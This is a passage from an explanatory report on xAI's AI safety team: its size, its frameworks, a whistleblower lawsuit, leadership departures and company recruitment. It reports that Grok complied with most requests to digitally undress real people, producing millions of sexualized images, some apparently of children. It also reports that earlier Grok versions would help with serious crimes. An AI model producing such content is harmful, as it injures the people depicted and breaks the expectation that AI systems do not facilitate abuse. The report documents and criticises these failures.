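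Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, gave another count under his own name. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports his testimony in October 2026 that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. Kim's time at xAI ended in September 2025, and safety training (teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, for example) is only part of an AI safety team's work, so he was not counting quite the same thing as the Post. The two figures still agree, but they may not be independent, because the Post's anonymous sources could include Kim or people he worked with.

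The Post counted only the people in charge of preventing major harms. It left out safety operations, the people who shaped Grok's personality in post-training, the hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs, and product safety, which had its own head. X also had safety teams. A count of everyone with "safety" in a job title would be much higher, but it would be a poor measure of how many people were working on weapons or deception.

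Both figures are consistent with somebody having taken one of the July jobs. A team of "two or three" could have grown from two to three with a single hire, and "most of 2025" doesn't exclude someone who started in the autumn. But even ten new hires would be hard to reconcile with what the Post's sources said, and the team lost its leader in December.

### What the team produced

That leader was Norman Mu, who posted a farewell on X. In *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, the blogger Moth quotes Mu as proud of xAI's first official risk management framework, its first model cards, and "our first several iterations of safety training".

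The framework and the model cards are public, and they are a respectable year's work for two or three people. The model's training is harder to judge from outside. When Grok 4 refuses a question about a nerve agent, the refusal may come from its training or from a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model. The low answer rates in the model card don't show which, because they were measured with the safeguards on.

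xAI did not keep to the framework for long. In the week that California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, The Information reported that xAI had already broken its August policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. The evidence was in xAI's own documents. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, had spotted it, and accused the company of "trying to do so quietly". So the team could write a limit, but the limit did not hold up a release.

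The California law also led xAI to write the framework's successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025. The company adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

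A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before xAI releases it. Despite the criticism, xAI kept its August limit on lying. It still had not finished a list of the steps towards a cyberattack at which Grok should stop helping. Meanwhile, it relied on Grok to refuse requests that showed clear criminal intent, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

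xAI wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". This is odd because the company had admitted in the Grok 4 model card that earlier versions would help with serious crimes.

The December framework gives safety staff some formal standing. Each identified risk gets a "risk owner", who watches for incidents and audits whether the company follows the framework. Employees may report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and xAI may shut a system down if keeping it running would make a catastrophe much more likely. But the company kept the right to release a model when the expected benefits outweigh a risk found in testing, and the framework does not give risk owners a veto.

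### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim says that xAI retaliated against him three months before it published that promise. He sued in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, represented by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) names SpaceX as well as xAI because SpaceX had bought xAI in February.

The fullest summary of the lawsuit is *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. According to the suit, the engineer, Kim, joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba then allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was to present to xAI's leaders on AI safety. Kim is seeking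 unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge.

The complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law, whether by discriminating or by spreading weapons of mass destruction. This claim matters legally because California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, and a disagreement with a manager about how cautious to be would not be enough by itself.

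Kim repeated the allegations before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he testified that he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features.

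xAI and SpaceX did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in June. At the council hearing Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs, said under oath that she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she thought this was a lie. It could also be true, since someone in government affairs need not know why an engineer left a year earlier, though it would mean the company had sent a witness who was unprepared for an obvious question. Neither Kang nor BKReader mentions a ruling or a settlement, and neither gives Ba's side.

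Kim has a financial interest in the case. He is also now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising xAI in 2025. His headcount is consistent with the Post's, but so far he is the only source for the conversations with Ba. If his dates are right, xAI got rid of a manager who was complaining about safety roughly two months after its employee wrote that it "urgently" needed safety staff, and probably while it was still advertising for them.

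### The December departures and the image scandal

Three senior people left a few months after Kim. The Post says they announced their departures in early December 2025 and had overseen product safety, AI safety and model behavior. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, CNN reporter Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Mu; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for Grok's personality and behavior. Moth places the departures in February 2026, the same week two co-founders resigned, but this cannot be right because Gold had already reported them in early January.

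Neither Gold nor the Post gives the three leaders' reasons for leaving. A source inside xAI told Gold that around that time Musk held a meeting with staff from several teams at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. The source also said Musk had complained of "over-censoring" for a long time.

Also in December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph in someone else's post. Late that month, users began asking it to undress women. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analyzed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of those that showed people, 53 percent showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 2 percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or under. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, estimated that Grok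 produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In its new framework, dated 30 December, xAI said that it monitors Grok on X and responds rapidly.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal unless someone hacks its prompts. The company first restricted image generation to paying users. It then said it would stop users from making revealing pictures of real people in places where such pictures are illegal, though the Post found that users in the United States could still make them. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

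The problem began before the safety leaders left. A worker on the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone were frequent from the spring of 2025 onwards, when all three leaders were still at the company, and estimated that Grok had complied with about 90 percent of them. In December, more people could use the tool and see the results. Stark's departure can't have helped, but Stark had been unable to stop this as head of product safety in June and probably would not have stopped it in January either.

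The scandal is better evidence about who could stop a release than about the work of Mu's team, which was responsible for other dangers. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to talk to. X's main defense against child abuse material compared uploads with a database of known images, so it could not recognize a picture that Grok had just made. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can also scan an image for children and make the model more careful when it finds one. This slows responses, takes more computing and leads the model to refuse some harmless requests.

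xAI had commercial reasons not to pay that price. Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok, and average daily downloads of the app rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December.

### "A dead org" and Musk's reply

Ba resigned on 10 February 2026, eight days after the sale to SpaceX. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes him as the co-founder who led research and safety, and reports that six of the twelve founders had left by then. Ba was nominally xAI's most senior safety executive, but if Kim is telling the truth, he was also the main obstacle to safety work there.

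The harshest criticism of the team came out that week. A former employee told The Verge, in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in the image model or the chatbot. He said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Other outlets repeated a phrase from the same report, that safety at xAI was a "dead org", although Moth credits it to TechCrunch.

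"Zero safety" is an exaggeration. xAI had filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it had published test results. The man had also left before the latest reorganization, so he could not describe its effects firsthand. His account is more believable as a complaint about influence, because it fits what Gold's source said about the meeting with Musk. It fits less well with Kim's lawsuit, in which Musk is the one who wanted safety testing. Both may be right if Musk favored testing for weapons but disliked limits on sexual and offensive content.

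Musk answered by defending the absence of a separate safety department at xAI, which he said did not need one "because everyone's job is safety". He called the alternative a "fake department" with no power that exists to calm outsiders. He wrote that Tesla "has no safety team and is the safest car", and he made the same argument about SpaceX and its rockets.

He has a point about powerless departments. xAI's own safety staff may have been powerless, since they wrote a policy and the company broke it within weeks. Engineers who build a product also know best where it can fail. For example, the people who ran the July code update, whatever their job titles, were best placed to prevent the Hitler posts.

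The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. When a rocket explodes, the failure is obvious, and regulators can order car recalls and ground rockets. A chatbot that explains a step in making a pathogen appears to the engineer on duty to be working normally. Someone has to look for that failure and have the specialist knowledge to recognize it. Shared responsibility also requires that any engineer be able to stop a release. Another former employee told The Verge that xAI staff settled many decisions about what to ship in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. Objecting there means contradicting the owner in front of all one's colleagues.

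Musk, however, explained some of the departures by saying that xAI had reorganized to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

### Recruitment in 2026

xAI was recruiting safety staff at about the time Musk was defending its lack of a safety department. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that, after the image scandal, the company pushed to hire more people for its AI safety team and advertised several other safety jobs. The Security job had already reappeared in January.

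Much of this recruitment was for different work, however. The Post quotes one of the new advertisements, for someone to build machine-learning models that detect "abuse, spam, and child safety" violations. xAI had posted an Applied Safety job with the same duties in October 2025, so this vacancy was probably older than the scandal. The job also had little to do with weapons or deceptive models.

Two further advertisements, both undated, are for managers. On its own job board, xAI sought a Safety Operations Manager to lead the analysts who train Grok to enforce the company's terms of service. It told applicants that they would help by "minimizing existential risks", though the work is content moderation. The other advertisement, *Manager, Law Enforcement Response Team*, matches a job that the Post mentions. The manager would keep "Safety Leadership and Counsel" informed, so xAI evidently had,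 or expected to have, somebody in charge of safety.

No headcount has come out since this second drive. The company last spoke publicly about its safety staff at the October hearing, which it attended only under subpoena, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports. Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible. Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). So some kind of safety team existed in October 2026, but Castillo Madrid was talking about product safety, and Grok could still make the kind of image that had caused the scandal in January.
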